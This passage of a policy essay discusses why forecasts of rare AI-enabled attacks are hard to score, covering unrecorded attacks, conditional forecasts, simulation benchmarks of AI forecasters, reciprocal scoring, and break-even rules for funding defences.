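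The forecaster could instead give two probabilities, 20% if the ministry does nothing and 2% if it acts. Once the ministry acts, nobody can score the 20% forecast that prompted it to act. Likewise, the experts in the 2025 biorisk study estimated a risk of 0.4%, assuming that frontier models stayed closed and DNA screening became law. Nobody can score that estimate unless governments adopt both measures.

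Comparing two conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about causation. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believed that mandates save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

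The same could happen with restrictions on open-weight models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat becomes serious, which would make the yearly risk of an attack 5% instead of 1%. Restrictions would halve the risk in either case, and governments would adopt them in 80% of the serious cases but only 10% of the others. An accurate forecaster would give a 1.8% risk with restrictions and 1.2% without them. A careless reader would conclude that restrictions cause attacks. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. That isolates the policy's effect, but usually nobody can observe both outcomes.

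### Attacks missing from the record

Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks are checked against a public record that includes an attack only if somebody detects it, recognises AI's part in it and discloses both. If that happens for one attack in five, a true rate of 1.5% a year appears in the record as 0.3%. A forecast of 0.3% would then look more accurate than a forecast of 1.5%, even though 1.5% is the true rate.

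Governments can hide even deadly events. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. AI's role in an attack would be easier to miss than the attack itself, since investigators might identify a pathogen without finding the attacker's conversations with a model.

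Question writers can avoid some of this by asking about public events, but those events may not be what a planner wants to know about. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts of whether states would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. Under that rule Israel counts as a "no", although it is widely believed to have had such weapons for decades.

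Errors in recording whether an attack happened also make these forecasts hard to validate. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an automated search system. If 1,000 questions each concern an event with a 0.3% chance, about three of the events should occur. A 1% error rate would add about ten false ones, raising the recorded frequency to 1.3%. A forecaster who gave each event a 1.5% chance would then look better calibrated than one who correctly gave it 0.3%.

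### Models change before the questions resolve

The 250-year calculation assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic when developers release new models every few months. If the yearly risk starts at 0.3% and doubles every two years, it passes 1.5% in less than five years. There would still be a 97% chance of no attack in the first five years, and that absence would seem to support the lower forecast even though the higher one had become more accurate.

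Another flaw is that a question about whether an attack will happen "before 2030" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that forecasters who discount the future give more weight to outcomes that are scored sooner. Someone who believes the chance is 1.5%, expects any attack to come early, and cares half as much about a distant score as an immediate one would do best under Brier scoring by reporting about 3%.

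### Who judges the forecasts

When there are no outcomes to compare with a risk model, its builders often ask experts whether its results look reasonable. GovAI's reviewers, for instance, saw Righetti's figures first, which may have influenced them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The problem is worse when the same experts supply a model's inputs and judge its outputs, because results based on their own mistakes will look right to them. A ministry could test for influence by giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a version with the attack rates multiplied by ten, and telling them about the change afterwards. If those reviewers gave higher estimates than the others, their estimates would partly reflect the figures they had been shown.

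Specialists do not necessarily exaggerate the dangers they study. Tetlock and colleagues expected some exaggeration from experts on nuclear proliferation, but the experts overestimated the risk less than non-experts did.

Scoring old forecasts also depends on people's judgement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that they were often too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and there was rarely a simple baseline to show how hard the predictions had been. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study to do better, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy also found many of the same limitations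 in Kott and Perconti's study of military technologies.

Even when a question is well defined, a forecast's score depends partly on luck, because history happens only once. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, which they considered moderately plausible, and found that the experts' advantage grew. The advantage disappeared when they rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had occurred.

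### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

A ministry that can't score forecasts of attacks may trust forecasters who have done well on other questions. It then assumes that their skill extends to longer periods and much rarer events.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. Tetlock and colleagues used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times faster on the border questions than on the proliferation questions. Expertise can apparently stay useful for decades in one subject but give no advantage in a related one, though only 15 proliferation specialists took part. The answer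 scale also moved in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters were told to round very small chances down, so those who believed 0.3% and 1.5% would both have answered zero.

Forecasters get little practice with events that rare, because tournament organisers tend to avoid them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions to select questions whose answer is "not almost certainly true or false". Such questions make a better contest, but a good record on them is weak evidence that someone can distinguish a 0.3% probability from a 1.5% one.

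Simulations can supply the missing events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity and replayed each situation 1,000 times with different random numbers. They took the share of replays with a given disaster as its true probability and compared it with forecasts from 24 AI models. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models exaggerating less. No model did better than someone who answered 5% every time, although that person would have the advantage of knowing that none of the true probabilities was higher.

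In a second game, nine models beat the base rate on rare events. These models gave the lowest probabilities in general, which made their forecasts worse on ordinary questions. Some apparent skill at forecasting rare events may therefore be just a tendency to give low probabilities. The models received only a written summary of each game, and most had little time to reason, so the exact errors may differ in other systems. A ministry should still be wary of an AI forecast of 5% for an attack that has never happened. It could run a similar test on simulated attacks, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulated attackers' choices were.

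The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on questions that had resolved in the 2022 existential risk tournament with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Choosing the most accurate forecasters therefore wouldn't have settled whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones. The forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial's results also disagreed widely about outbreaks. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, since nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

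### Partial remedies

Near-term indicators replace one distant question with several that will resolve soon. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes using clusters of such questions as early signs of which scenario is emerging. Suppose a certain kind of failed plot has a 60% chance of coming to light within two years if the higher risk estimate is right, and a 20% chance if the lower one is. Seeing such a plot would triple the odds in favour of the higher estimate, and it would take about 90 years without an attack to shift them equally far the other way. But the 60% and 20% are judgements too, and nobody can validate them without many similar cases. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that good near-term proxies for extreme risks are hard to find.

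Conditional trees make those judgements explicit. Experts name events that would change their minds, then estimate the final risk with and without each one. If an indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, and the risk is 1.5% with it and 0.25% without it, the overall risk must be 0.5%:

0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.5%

If an expert gives a different total, others can spot the mistake immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Metaculus now hosts the four most informative indicators alongside the study's final question, whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The indicators can resolve much sooner than the final question, but the tree helps only if the experts chose informative branches and update their forecasts as they said they would.

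Reciprocal scoring does not use the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with answers due within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to reciprocal scoring, Brier scoring or no scoring. On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. But people in the reciprocal scoring group predicted the answers of a superforecaster panel instead of each other's answers. *Mechanisms for belief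 elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore considers the experiment closer to a related method, and it remains unclear how well reciprocal scoring works in other settings.

The method assumes that at least some participants work hard and that careful people will reach similar answers. Otherwise, everyone could settle on the first figure from a web search. The method also discourages people from using private information. An analyst who knows of a secret plot would score best by ignoring it if the other group hasn't heard of it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with classified information if no member is allowed to see it.

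Back-testing applies a forecasting method to the past, using only what people knew then. A ministry could give a method the cyber incidents recorded up to 2023 and see how well it predicts those of 2024 and 2025. This test assumes that the record is reasonably complete and that future attackers will resemble past ones. Hindsight is also hard to remove. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected the institute's later importance. An AI forecaster's training data may also include the events it is supposed to predict. Back-testing is therefore more useful for checking simple statistical forecasts of common ransomware attacks than for checking an AI's forecasts of unprecedented attacks.

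Randomised trials can test one part of a forecast quickly. Suppose our two forecasters disagree because one expects 5% of novices with AI to complete the laboratory tasks and the other expects 25%. An eight-week trial with 77 such novices would probably show which forecaster is closer, because the first would expect about four successes and the second about 19. The trial won't help if they disagree about how many people want to cause an epidemic. Using it as evidence about attacks also assumes that success with harmless materials in a supplied laboratory is a reasonable guide to success elsewhere.

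Sealing forecasts can overcome some of the difficulty that secrecy creates. Analysts record their probabilities, reasons and resolution rules, then lock the file. They can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. Years later, an auditor with the necessary clearance compares the forecasts with classified and public records. Sealing prevents analysts from changing their forecasts after the fact and avoids showing adversaries a ranking they could exploit. It works only if the auditor is independent, the agency keeps the records, and somebody eventually opens the file. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the organisers of even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts. The agency also can't learn much from auditing one forecast of a rare attack, so it should seal many forecasts,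 including some of more frequent events.

### Acting on numbers that nobody has validated

Sceptics think such estimates can do more harm than good. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls. An official who reads "0.3% a year" in a briefing may treat it like an insurer's accident rate and never learn that a quarter of the experts surveyed said 1% or more. The National Research Council took a similar position on the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

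The opposing argument is that a decision about a defence implies a judgement of the risk even when nobody states a number. Suppose a defence costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. If expected damage is all that matters, rejecting the defence makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 0.2%. Officials who reject it without estimating the risk are acting as if they believed that, but they have given no estimate for others to question.

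The second argument seems stronger for a ministry's own decisions, because the ministry has to choose something and a written estimate is easier to challenge than an unwritten one. The argument doesn't justify giving a minister one figure without its range, or ranking two threats when the difference between their estimates is much smaller than the disagreement among experts.

### When the disagreement doesn't change the decision

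The rule behind the port's trigger works for any defence. A ministry that wants to minimise expected losses should buy when:

yearly risk > yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × damage)

The table applies this to three alternative defences, each of which would halve the risk of an attack that causes $100 billion of damage.

| Yearly cost | Break-even risk | If the risk is 0.3% | If the risk is 1.5% |
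| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50m | 0.1% | Buy | Buy |
| $400m | 0.8% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $1bn | 2% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The disagreement matters only for the $400m defence. If the ministry considers the two estimates equally likely, it should buy that defence, with an expected net benefit of $50m a year. Knowing which estimate was right would raise the expected net benefit to $175m, so better evidence would be worth up to $125m a year. This could easily justify a trial that tests the main reason for the disagreement.

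A decision that holds for these two forecasters may not hold for a whole panel. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or lower. At 0.005%, even the $50m defence would save only $2.5m a year. But if it also saved $48m a year by helping hospitals with ordinary outbreaks, preventing attacks would have to save only $2m a year, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.004%.

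The ministry should also vary its other assumptions. If attackers adapt and the $50m defence removes only a tenth of the risk, its break-even point rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. At 0.3%, it would then no longer be worth buying without the savings on ordinary outbreaks.
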